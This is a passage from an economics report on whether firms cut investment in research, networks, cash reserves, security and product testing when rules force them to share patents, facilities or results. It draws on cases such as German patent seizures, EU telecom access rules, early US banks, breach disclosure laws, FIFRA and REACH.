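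Baten and colleagues suggest that competition explains the result. Inventors entered fields that were new to them, and the increase was largest where there had been little competition. They note that the war had left the licensed fields at a disadvantage, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate.

Patents are an imperfect measure of research here, because German firms that had lost their American patents may have sought new ones to replace them without doing any more research. The draft has some evidence against this. Patents that their owners later renewed, which were probably the more valuable ones, rose by 25 per cent in the licensed fields.

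German firms patented more after losing their patents, while the American companies in Scherer's research patented less. This may be because the Germans lost only existing patents, and new ones were safe unless there was another war. The American orders could also cover later inventions, as Bell's did, so a company that patented a new invention might have to license it, which it could avoid by keeping the invention secret.

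### Leasing telephone lines to rivals

A telephone network is much harder to share than a patent. When a rival leases a line to someone's home, the owner usually loses a customer. European regulators required the large established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks at regulated prices, so that new companies could offer telephone and internet service without laying their own lines to every home.

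Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 operators in 20 European countries over ten years. They found that such access rules reduced investment by both individual companies and the industry as a whole.

Countries with strict rules might differ from others in many ways. Regulators might also respond to investment, for example by imposing strict rules where the main company had built a network worth leasing. Grajek and Röller's model allows for this, and for new and established companies responding differently to rules and to each other's investment. The result still depends on how well the model describes these influences, because the rules were not assigned at random.

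Deutsche Telekom's involvement in the study is another reason for caution. Grajek and Röller state in a 2011 presentation that the company, which owns Germany's main telephone network and would benefit from weaker access rules, initiated and supported the study. The result could still be right, but this involvement makes independent evidence more valuable. Cambini and Rondi cite an earlier study by Waverman and colleagues, which also found that regulating the price of access discouraged investment by both established companies and newcomers.

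An access rule can discourage investment even when the regulated price covers the full cost of the network. Suppose laying fibre in a new area would cost a company 100. The network will be worth 240 if customers want faster internet and nothing if they don't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 120, so the company builds.

Now suppose the regulator lets rivals lease the network at cost plus 10 per cent. The owner receives 110 if the network succeeds and nothing if it fails. The average return is now only 55, less than the 100 the network costs, so the company doesn't build. To make the project worthwhile, the regulator would have to let the owner receive at least 200 from a successful network, which customers and politicians might see as an outrageous profit.

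Some of the missing investment may have been duplication, such as a second cable in the same street. Grajek and Röller's result is for total spending, so it does not show how much of the missing investment was duplication.

### Lease first and build later

Supporters of access rules argue that leasing lines helps newcomers eventually build their own networks. A company with no customers cannot afford to lay cables, but if it leases lines first, it can win customers and use the income to build.

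For example, suppose each customer in a district brings in 30 a month, and running a separate network there costs 600 a month. A newcomer with 10 customers would lose 300 a month on its own network. If it can lease lines for 20 each, it makes 100 a month instead. Once it has 50 customers, it would make 500 a month by leasing but 900 with its own network, so it builds one.

The plan fails if the rent is too low. At a rent of 10, the newcomer with 50 customers makes 1,000 a month by leasing, more than it would make by building, so it never builds. A regulator could start with a low rent and raise it later, but newcomers would lobby against the increase, and by then many households would be their customers.

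Grajek and Röller's findings are evidence against the argument, at least for the rules European countries had. If newcomers had moved from leasing to building on a large scale, their investment should have made up for some of what the established companies no longer spent, but total investment was still lower. Supporters could reply that newcomers needed more than ten years, or that regulators set the wrong rents.

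Investment is also only one aim of an access rule. Leasing can lower prices and increase choice long before anyone builds a second network. Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether access rules helped broadband spread faster.

### Why some firms kept investing

Timing explains much of the difference between patents and telephone networks. Bell and the German chemical firms had to share inventions they had already paid for, so losing the patents could affect only their future plans. A company that would have to share a new cable can still choose not to lay it.

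A single seizure may have lasting effects if firms expect another. Among the patent cases, the American antitrust orders come closest to a rule that firms could anticipate, since courts and officials issued more than 100 of them in less than 20 years. Large companies must have known that they could be next, yet Scherer and his fellow students found little harm to research. But a company could hope to avoid an order by not abusing its market position, while a rule that applied to every successful invention would be harder to escape.

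Paying the owner matters most for investments not yet made. Bell gave away its old patents but could charge nearly normal royalties for new ones, so a new invention remained almost as profitable as before. The fibre example shows that a "reasonable" payment can still be too low, because it can cover the cost of one successful project without covering the failures. This would be a particular problem in pharmaceuticals, where companies test many molecules that never become drugs.

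The effect of sharing also depends on who receives the invention. Bell lost little when a maker of hearing aids or computers used the transistor, because Bell did not sell those products. Xerox and the telephone companies had to help direct competitors. Xerox responded by improving its copiers, while investment by the telephone companies seems to have fallen. One difference is that Xerox could keep customers by designing a better copier, whereas a telephone company that improved its network might have to lease the improvements to its rivals too.

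Firms that must license their patents can protect new work by keeping it secret. This helps explain why their research held up, but it also means the public learns less from it. By contrast, a telephone company can't hide a cable it uses, so it may not build one if it dislikes the terms on which it would have to share it.

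## Do firms protect themselves less when they pool reserves or security information?

Banks that could draw on other banks' cash seem to have held somewhat less of their own. Firms that share computer security information may also spend less on protection, though they may spend more if customers reward them for it. As with research, some of the lost spending may only have duplicated what others were doing.

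### Why banks rely on each other's cash

A bank has to keep some cash in case depositors withdraw their money. Cash earns little or nothing, while loans earn interest, but a bank that lends too much may have to sell its loans at a loss to repay depositors. Withdrawals rarely hit every bank at once, so a bank with spare cash can lend to one that is short.

In *Preference shocks, liquidity, and central bank policy*, Bhattacharya and Gale (1987) found that banks with free access to an interbank loan market hold too few liquid assets, according to a summary by Bhattacharya and Fulghieri (1994).

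A made-up example with two banks shows how this can happen. Each year one bank, equally likely to be either, faces sudden withdrawals of 20 units of cash in a mild year or 40 in a severe one. Half of the years are severe. Holding a unit of cash costs a bank 0.06 a year in lost interest, while raising one by selling loans in a hurry costs 0.20.

A bank on its own would hold 20 in cash. It needs that money one year in two, so each unit saves it 0.10 a year on average, more than the 0.06 it loses in interest. It would need another 20 only one year in four, so each of those units would save 0.05 a year, less than the lost interest, and the bank doesn't hold them.

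Now suppose that each bank must lend its spare cash to the other free of charge.

| Arrangement | Cash per bank | Interest lost | Average loss from selling loans | Total cost per bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Sharing, and each bank decides how much cash to hold | 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sharing, and each bank must hold 20 | 20 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

When the banks share cash but each chooses how much to hold, they hold a total of 20, enough for a mild year. More cash would help in a severe year, but half the time it would help the other bank. Each bank counts only its own half of the benefit, which is worth less than the lost interest. Sharing still leaves both banks better off than before. They would do better still if each held 20, but neither would keep a promise to do so, because a bank that cut its cash to zero while the other held 20 would lower its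 own cost from 1.2 to 1.0 and raise the other's to 2.2.

The usual response is a reserve requirement, a rule that sets the minimum amount of cash each bank must hold, because it removes this choice. It works only if the regulator can see how much cash each bank has and judge how much it needs.

The example assumes that banks lend for free. A bank that could charge a high price for its cash in severe years would have more reason to hold some. Bhattacharya and Gale found that banks hold too little even when they lend at a market interest rate. In their model, only the bank itself knows how much its depositors want to withdraw. A central bank can insure unlucky banks by lending to them cheaply, but it can't tell them from banks that kept too little cash. Bhattacharya and Gale therefore see a reason to combine subsidised loans with reserve requirements on whatever liquid assets the central bank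 can observe.

However, *How Should Bank Liquidity Be Regulated* (2017) describes a model by Allen and Gale, built on the same framework, in which markets provide the right amount of liquidity without intervention. The case for reserve requirements depends on how far real markets fall short of the markets in that model.

### Did banks with access to others' cash hold less?

In the early 1900s, the US federal government chartered national banks and required them to hold cash worth at least 6 per cent of their deposits, even in country towns. State governments chartered the other banks and often required less. Iowa, for example, required only 2.5 per cent.

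Bankers widely believed that national banks would have to rescue state banks in a crisis, because the failure of one bank could start a run on the others. No law required such rescues. Carlson and Jaremski (2020), in *Liquidity Requirements, Free-Riding, and the Implications for Financial Stability*, tested whether state banks took advantage of this expectation, using records from 25 states between 1905 and 1909. They concentrated on towns with 4 to 19 banks.

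A typical state bank held an estimated 5.6 per cent of its assets in cash where state rules were at least as strict as the national ones, and 5.1 per cent where they were less strict. The gap was wider in towns where national banks did more of the business and held more cash. This is better evidence of free riding than the gap alone, since a bank under less strict rules can hold less cash whatever its neighbours do. In cities with 20 or more banks, this widening was too weak to distinguish from chance.

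The Panic of 1907 tested this reliance on others. A cash reduction of half a percentage point was associated with a 0.2 to 0.5 percentage point higher chance that a bank would close between 1906 and 1908. Carlson and Jaremski count a bank as closed if it stopped reporting. State banks relied less on their neighbours' cash in the two years after the panic, perhaps because the surviving banks had learned that their neighbours might not help.

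The founding of the Federal Reserve in 1913 gave banks another source of cash. Member banks could borrow from it directly. Most state banks did not join, but they could borrow from members. *Interbank Networks in the Shadows of the Federal Reserve Act* (Anderson, Erol and Ordoñez, 2022) compares the accounts of 146 Virginia state banks in 1911 and 1922. Cash fell from 4.8 to 3.2 per cent of their assets, and deposits in other banks fell from 12.9 to 7.7 per cent. The number of these banks that had borrowed from another bank rose from 37 to 82. The Bank of Warm Springs owed other banks $20,000 in 1911 and $61,500 in 1922.

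Anderson and colleagues do not formally test whether the Federal Reserve caused these changes. Virginia had relaxed its reserve requirements in 1915, which could explain part of the fall in cash. In their theoretical model, access to public funds helps a bank survive problems that affect it alone, but makes the banking system more vulnerable to problems that affect all banks.

Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators have made large international banks hold enough safe, liquid assets to meet certain obligations. Stulz, Taboada and van Dijk (2022), in *The Determinants of Bank Liquid Asset Holdings*, found that large banks have held far more liquid assets since the crisis than their earlier behaviour would predict. But Carlson and Jaremski cite a study by Yankov which found that insurers, asset managers and other financial firms not covered by the rule reduced their liquid assets and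 relied more on credit lines from banks. A reserve requirement can therefore shift free riding to firms that don't have to meet it.

Banks may also cut back on other kinds of protection. *Liquidity Coinsurance and Bank Capital* (Castiglionesi, Feriozzi and colleagues, 2012) found that US banks that were more active in lending to and borrowing from each other held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. In the paper's theory, a bank that can borrow from others when depositors withdraw has less need for capital as a cushion, so holding less need not be free riding.

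### Sharing information about attacks

Firms that tell each other about attempted break-ins, and about the defences that worked, can save money much as banks do. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that join such an arrangement. In the simplest version, firm 1's protection depends on

*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂.

Here *x*₁ is what firm 1 spends on security, *x*₂ is what firm 2 spends, and *θ*₂ is the fraction of its security information that firm 2 shares. Suppose each firm would spend 90 on its own, but now shares half of its information. Each then spends 60 and gets the equivalent of another 30 from its partner, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

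Firms may stop sharing if they can decide how much to share. If firm 1 shares nothing, firm 2 has to spend 90 again. Firm 1 still receives half of the resulting information, so it needs to spend only 45, down from 60 when both share. Firm 2 now gets nothing in return for its information and has no reason to keep sharing it. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without a further incentive, neither firm will share anything. A law could require firms to report, but officials would struggle to tell whether a report had left out the useful part.

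Security stays the same in this version because one firm's spending is a perfect substitute for the other's. Gordon and colleagues also give two examples in which it is not. In both, a firm receives help worth 1 from its partner, and a breach would cost it 100:

- With one formula for the risk, the firm cuts its spending from 9 to 6.1, and the chance of a breach still falls from 10 to 7.1 per cent.
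- With another, it cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent.

The firm's total expected cost falls either way, so it is better off even in the second case. Its customers may not be, because the model counts only the firm's own losses. Firms that are forced to share still spend less than would be best for the two of them together, because each ignores how its spending helps its partner.

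Gordon and colleagues' solution is to charge each firm for its partner's losses. Suppose firm 2 would lose 1,000 in a breach, and the chance of a breach would be 5 per cent if both firms shared fully and spent the right amount. Firm 1 receives a fixed payment of 50 but must pay 1,000 if firm 2 suffers a breach. If both firms comply, firm 1 breaks even on average. If firm 1 hides information and raises firm 2's risk to 8 per cent, it loses 30 on average. The scheme requires someone to verify losses after a breach and to know beforehand how likely a breach would be if both firms complied, which would be difficult in practice.

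### When sharing encourages spending

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, when one firm shares more information or invests more in security, the other responds by doing more of both.

Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference mainly to their assumption that security brings in customers. Gordon and colleagues treat security only as a way to avoid losses, so help from a partner makes a firm's own spending less necessary. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that customers also buy more from a firm when they know it is working with a competitor to prevent breaches. The firm can then charge more, which makes each customer it gains through better security more valuable.

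For example, a $400 security upgrade might attract 100 customers. The upgrade would lose money if each customer brought a profit of $3, but make money if the partner's cooperation raised that profit to $5.

The two models also measure investment differently. Gordon and colleagues measure what a firm spends. Gal-Or and Ghose's measure can also represent the level of security a firm reaches, and a firm with good information from its partner might reach a higher level for less money. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

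Competition strengthens Gal-Or and Ghose's result. Firms with similar products tend to cut prices to win each other's customers, and greater trust in the whole industry reduces the pressure to do so. But a firm that reports a breach risks its reputation if the report leaks. In 2003 Next Generation Software Services stopped working with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, because it believed CERT had passed its findings to potential competitors. If sharing drove away more customers than it attracted, the firms in the model would share nothing.

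### Depending on the weakest member

A firm's safety can depend on other firms even when they share no information, which Kunreuther and Heal (2002) call interdependent security in their paper of the same name. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' luggage. Screening removes the danger from bags the airline checks in itself, but not from bags transferred from other airlines, which it has no time to examine. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had come from another airline's flight.

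In their numerical example, an airline without screening has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10 per cent chance of passing one to the other airline. The example uses probabilities far higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple. Losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. The table gives the expected cost to one airline.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
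|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline doesn't | 200 | 280 |

Screening costs an airline 185. If the other airline also screens, screening prevents an average loss of 200, so it is worth the cost. If the other doesn't, a transferred bag may still blow up the plane, so screening prevents an average loss of only 180 and isn't worth the cost. Both airlines may therefore screen, or neither may, although both would be better off if both did.

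The incentive to buy protection can be much weaker on computer networks, since one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and losses, a firm would pay up to 180 for protection if one other firm on the network was unprotected, 77 if nine were, and about 1 if 49 were.

When a few firms buy protection, the rest will sometimes follow. Suppose ten firms share a network, and no firm will buy protection if the other nine have none. Once three firms have it, each of the others gains by buying it too, and the first three then have good reason to keep it. A subsidy or a legal requirement for those three could be enough to get all ten protected.

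Kunreuther and Heal discuss several other remedies. If an airline had to pay for the damage its bags did to others, it would be willing to spend up to 300 on screening. But investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bomb, and courts would often struggle to decide who was to blame. An industry association could instead require its members to screen bags and to refuse those from airlines that don't. Similarly, the clearing house that settled payments between New York's banks made every member, including those with state charters, meet the national banks' reserve requirement.

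### Laws that make firms disclose breaches

In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell customers when someone gained unauthorised access to their personal data. By 2018 every other state had a similar law. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves and that embarrassed firms would improve their security.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, studied 213,810 US firms using archived records of the software that ran their websites. Old software is easier to attack, and he found that firms using it were more likely to suffer a breach. After California's law on disclosing breaches, firms based there used software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been. The difference was about ten days on average and about a month for the most popular websites. He calls the effect modest. He compared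 Californian firms with firms in other states, but those with Californian customers also had to obey the law, so the estimate may be too low.

The laws may have helped customers more directly. Romanosky and colleagues examined reports to the Federal Trade Commission and other data in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*. In their published estimate, which Murciano-Goroff cites, the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. People who know about a breach can watch their bank accounts, so identity theft could fall even if firms did nothing.

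Firms also responded to exemptions. Many of the laws excuse a company from notifying customers if the lost data were encrypted. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker found more encryption in states with this exemption. Encryption limits the harm to customers from a breach, but it doesn't prevent the breach, and the exemption lets the firm avoid telling them about it.

Researchers disagree about whether breaches became rarer. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in their number or size, while other researchers who also compared states before and after their laws found a significant fall. Breaches are hard to count because the laws make firms report some that they would once have kept secret.

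Firms probably responded differently to breach disclosure laws. According to *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, firms under stricter laws, or at greater risk of a breach, invested more in computer security. Other firms did not, and their risk rose. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that firms held more cash after the laws passed, apparently because disclosure made a breach more costly. Firms cut their investment after suffering a breach.

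These studies reveal little about free riding, because a letter notifying customers of a breach rarely helps other firms prevent attacks. They do bear on Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that customers reward security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) points out that if customers keep buying after a breach, disclosure laws lose the main pressure that was supposed to make firms improve security.

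Other rules require firms to report incidents to an authority rather than to their customers. The European Union's NIS2 directive, for instance, gives many important firms 24 hours to send a first warning of a serious incident. Such reports can include technical details that would help other firms, and confidentiality reduces the harm to the sender's reputation. But confidential reports put less pressure on firms to improve and give researchers less to study. Findings about breach notification laws may not apply to confidential reporting.

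### Inspection in the nuclear industry

US nuclear operators share the cost of accidents but also inspect one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy liability insurance for its own reactors. If an accident costs more than this insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor.

The companies also share what they learn. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates reports of failures and mistakes. A relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before the accident, but the lesson had not reached the staff at Three Mile Island, where the same thing happened. INPO also inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies.

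Sharing liability gives companies a reason to accept these inspections. Suppose 50 companies split the cost of any accident equally, and one of them could make a repair that costs 5 and reduces the expected cost of accidents by 10. That company's share of the savings would be only 0.2, so it wouldn't spend 5 on the repair. But the other 49 would together save 9.8, so they have a reason to send someone to find the fault and press for the repair.

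Insurance prices can also encourage a company to make the repair, as they could encourage farmers to build terraces. If an insurer checked the repair and then lowered the company's premium by 6, the company would gain by making the repair. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

Kunreuther and Heal explain why it helps to have one insurer cover every firm. In their airline example, if only one airline screened, an insurer covering just that airline would lower its premium by 180, which is less than the 185 that screening costs. An insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and lower each premium by 200.

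The evidence that inspection and pricing overcame free riding in the nuclear industry is much weaker than the argument for it. US plants became more reliable and had fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, but tighter government regulation after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience could also explain this. Every US operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether poorly rated plants improved.

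Inspectors can miss serious problems too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, despite inspections by INPO and the government.

It is also unclear how much free riding inspectors needed to prevent. The pool covers harm to other people, but an operator that neglects safety may also destroy its own reactor, as the owners of Three Mile Island did. The risk of that loss gave operators a strong reason to be careful even without inspectors.

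## Will firms still test for danger if they must share the results?

A firm that has to publish whatever its tests reveal may choose not to test, since no law can make it disclose what it does not know. Governments avoid this problem for pesticides and industrial chemicals by keeping a product off the market until somebody has tested it. They also make firms share the results with competitors, usually for payment. These laws have probably prevented many repeated tests, but there is little evidence on whether they have changed the number of new tests.

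### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky. Buyers would pay 100 for a safe one and 60 for a risky one, but neither they nor the firm can tell which it is without a test that costs 8.

If the firm must disclose any result, buyers know that a firm reporting no result isn't hiding a bad one, so they pay 80 for an untested product. A tested product sells for 100 or 60 depending on the result, which is also 80 on average, but the test costs 8. Testing would therefore leave the firm with an average of 72, so no firm tests.

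Now suppose that the firm may withhold its result. If every firm tests, those with good results will show them, so buyers assume that any product without a disclosed result is risky and pay 60 for it. A firm that skipped the test would also get 60, because it could not prove that it had no result to hide. Testing leaves it with 72 on average, so it tests.

An agreement among the firms to stop testing would not hold either. If none of them tested, buyers would pay 80 for a product without a result. A firm that secretly tested could then sell at 100 after a good result, or hide a bad result and sell at 80. After paying for the test, it would average 82, which is 2 more than it would get by keeping to the agreement.

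Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, also found that mandatory disclosure can deter testing, even in a model where tests are free: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has run the test and disliked the result. Under a disclosure law, they can believe that a silent seller never ran the test, because the seller would have had to share the result.

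### When fewer tests are no loss

When the firms in the example may keep quiet, each ends up with 72 instead of 80. Buyers gain nothing, since they pay what the product is worth to them either way. The test sorts safe products from risky ones, but nobody uses the result to prevent harm, so the 8 spent on testing is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and that sellers should have to disclose what they find.

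A firm may still run a useful test when the law requires it to disclose the result. Suppose the firm can make a risky product safe for 10 once it knows about the problem. If it tests, it ends up with 100 half the time and 90 the other half, for an average of 95. After paying 8 for the test, it has 87, which is more than the 80 it would get for an untested product, so it tests.

This works because the firm receives the whole benefit of the test, which is 15 before subtracting the test's cost. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that firms usually receive less, because some customers would have been willing to pay more than the price. When demand follows a straight line, a firm in their model gets exactly half of what the information is worth to society. A test worth 15 to society would bring the firm 7.5, so the firm would not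 spend 8 on it.

Letting firms hide bad results could make up for this, since a test is worth more to a firm that can choose what to reveal. But some buyers then pay too much for a risky product. If only half the firms can afford to test in the earlier example of a product that the firm cannot repair, then of every four products, two are untested, one has a good result and one has a bad result that its firm conceals. Buyers can't tell the three silent firms apart and pay each of them about 73, the average value of their products. The firm with the risky product receives about 13 too much, and the two that did not test each receive about 7 too little.

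Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure reveals more good news, but mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms already have. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to tell which effect is larger.

### Firms that already suspect a problem

The analysis so far assumes that a firm knows no more than its customers before it tests. In practice, its engineers may already suspect a danger. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects water under the foundations and could pay a surveyor to find out.

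Suppose half the firms have good reason to think their product is safe, with a 20 per cent chance that it is risky. For the other half, the chance is 80 per cent. Buyers don't know which group a firm belongs to, and any firm that tests must disclose the result. As before, firms can't repair a risky product.

- A confident firm gets 92 on average by testing, or 84 after the cost. It would get at most 80 without a test, so it tests.
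- A worried firm gets 68 on average by testing, or 60 after the cost. Buyers will work out that only worried firms skip the test and pay 68 for an untested product, so the worried firm still does better without one.

The firms most likely to find a danger if they tested are therefore the ones that don't test. Bar-Gill and Porat show that this can be harmful when somebody could fix the problem if they knew about it. They also examine a compromise in which the seller doesn't have to disclose what it knows until after the sale. Someone who buys a house, for example, can then still repair it, and the seller has more reason to investigate than if it had to disclose before agreeing a price. The compromise would be less helpful to someone who should not have bought the product at all.

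Heavier penalties for hiding results may not make firms more open. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) presents a theoretical model in which sellers disclose less often when the damages for withholding information rise, or when courts are more likely to catch them. This can happen partly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product when the seller has said nothing about it.

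### A duty to test

The simplest remedy is to require firms to test as well as disclose. In the first example, a fine of more than 8 for selling an untested product would be enough. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should require them to disclose everything, because that requirement could no longer reduce testing.

Governments can't perfectly control which tests firms run. Polinsky and Shavell describe US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests for a heavier rider or of how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A regulator that doesn't know what a test costs or might reveal can also require a test that isn't worth running.

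Who designs the test also matters. *Test Design*, a theoretical study of certification, concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Buyers can learn from a pass that a product met the standard, but not by how much. The study finds that a higher standard could give buyers better information and reduce spending on tests, presumably because sellers with little hope of passing would not take them.

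### Liability for harm that a test would have found

Courts can give firms a reason to test without ordering any particular test. This is especially important when the people at risk are not customers. Suppose a risky product causes an average of 40 in harm to its users' neighbours. Buyers aren't affected and pay 100 whether or not the product is risky. A test still costs 8 and a repair 10.

| The firm must pay for | What it keeps if it doesn't test | What it keeps if it tests and makes any repair needed |
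|---|---|---|
| No harm | 100 | 87 |
| Only harm it knew about in advance | 100 | 87 |
| All harm, or all harm that a test would have found | 80 | 87 |

A firm that pays compensation only for dangers it knew about does best by not testing. If it must also pay for dangers it should have found, an untested product costs it an average of 20, and testing becomes cheaper.

Whether a disclosure duty discourages testing depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms avoid liability by taking enough care in manufacturing, so the rule gives them no further reason to learn about the remaining risk. It would give them a reason to test only if courts treated the failure to test as careless in itself. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers can then count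 on compensation and don't need to know the test results, so a disclosure duty no longer discourages testing.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, cite Shavell's earlier finding that strict liability leads firms to learn as much about their risks as is best for society. They show that insurance can undo this. An insured firm that knows nothing about its risk can pay a premium based on the average. If it investigates, it may face a higher premium or expensive precautions, so a cautious firm may choose not to investigate.

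### Pesticide tests in the United States

When a firm must test a product before selling it, competitors who want to sell the same product can either repeat the tests or rely on the first firm's results. Repeating the tests wastes money and may add nothing to what the regulator knows, but free access to the results would encourage firms to let others pay for the testing.

The US Congress has tried several solutions to this problem in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the pesticide law. Since 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide whether a pesticide would do unreasonable damage to the environment before registering it for sale. Congress also let the agency use one company's data to assess another's application, as long as the second company offered to pay the first. But the first company could block this by labelling its data a trade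 secret. Companies won several lawsuits over what counted as a secret, which stopped the agency from using much of the data it held.

Congress rewrote the rules in 1978. They now depend on the age of the data:

- For a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the company that supplied the data has ten years of exclusive use, starting when the agency registers the pesticide.
- Other companies can rely on data without the owner's permission for 15 years after the owner submitted them, if they offer compensation. Data still under exclusive use are not available in this way.
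- After that, anyone can rely on the data for free.

The periods of exclusive use and compensation overlap. If the agency takes two years to register a new pesticide, exclusive use ends 12 years after the company submitted its data, leaving only three years in which competitors must pay.

Under the U.S. Code's *7 USC 136a*, as published by GovInfo, the agency can consider an owner's data once a competitor offers to pay for it, even if the two sides have not settled the amount. If after 90 days they have not agreed on a sum or on how to reach one, either can begin binding arbitration. An owner that refuses to take part loses the right to compensation, so it can't use delay to keep a competitor out.

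### Why the first firm needs more than half the cost

A made-up example shows what exclusive use adds. Suppose a firm spends 15 to discover a new ingredient and another 12 on the safety data. The first ten years of sales are worth 24 to one firm selling alone, or 9 to each of two competing firms. Later sales are worth 8 to each of the two.

| Rule | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
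| The rival uses the data for free from the start | −10 | 17 |
| The rival pays half the data cost from the start | −4 | 11 |
| The first firm has ten years alone, then the rival pays half | 11 | 2 |

Splitting the cost of pesticide data is not enough, because the rival pays nothing toward discovering the ingredient. Pesticide companies, like drug companies, also have to pay for the chemicals that fail. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), an average company tested 20,000 chemicals for every one it brought to market and usually waited 14 to 22 years for any return.

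Cost sharing works much better when the ingredient is already known and only the data are missing. Without exclusive use or compensation, the firm that paid the 12 for testing would make a profit of 5 and its rival would make 17. Either firm would profit from testing alone, but each would wait for the other to do it. If they split the cost, each makes 11 whichever firm runs the tests, so neither has a reason to wait.

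### Monsanto's challenge

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. It sued, arguing that the government was taking its property by using these data for competitors or releasing them to the public. A lower court agreed that competitors were getting a free ride and blocked the rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984. It accepted that trade secrets are property, but decided that Monsanto's rights depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data:

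- Before October 1972, the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, for which the government would owe any compensation that arbitration did not provide.
- From October 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms. If it chose to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide, it could not complain that the government had taken them.

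Terms that a company knows in advance can still discourage new research, as with compulsory patent licences. The ruling on the law's constitutionality does not settle whether the 1978 terms give companies enough reason to develop new pesticides.

The court also accepted that Congress had a public purpose in avoiding "costly duplication of research" and bringing products to market faster, even though competitors would benefit most directly.

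FIFRA treats the public differently from competitors. Anyone who qualifies can ask to see the health and safety data, even data that contain trade secrets, although most manufacturing details remain protected. But the agency may not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A US competitor can pay to rely on a study without receiving a copy, which makes it harder for the competitor to use the study to win approval abroad.

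### Chemical tests in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. Unlike the US pesticide law, REACH covers thousands of substances that were already on sale, and it gives the first registrant no period of exclusive sales.

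Companies that register the same substance must do so jointly. A lead registrant submits the shared information on hazards, and each company adds details of its own business. A company may submit some information separately, for example if sharing it would reveal commercial secrets, but the company remains part of the joint registration.

The strictest sharing rules apply to tests on vertebrate animals. A company may not repeat an existing test and must ask the owner for access instead. If nobody has done a test that the law requires, the registrants must choose one company to do it for all of them, and the most demanding tests need the agency's approval first. Results become free for other registrants to use 12 years after a company submits them.

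The owner of a study and a newcomer who wants to use it must make every effort to agree on a price that is fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. If they fail, the usual fallback is to split the cost equally. The agency can let a newcomer refer to an animal study without the owner's consent if the newcomer negotiated seriously and the owner did not. The owner can then claim the newcomer's share of the cost in a national court.

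Suppose four companies have split a study costing €120,000, paying €30,000 each. If a fifth joins, it pays €24,000, and each of the first four gets €6,000 back. A company that joins late gains only the interest on its payment and the chance to see whether the substance passes its tests before paying.

An equal split can still be hard on small firms. A share of €24,000 comes to €250 a tonne for a company that sells 96 tonnes a year, but €2,000 a tonne for one that sells 12. Members can agree to divide costs by sales volume instead, but large companies have little reason to offer this.

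Small firms complained that lead registrants charged high prices for access and did not explain them. In 2016 the European Commission adopted more detailed rules, which require companies to itemise their costs, charge each member only for the information it needs to register, and have a way to refund earlier members when new ones join.

### How large the payments are

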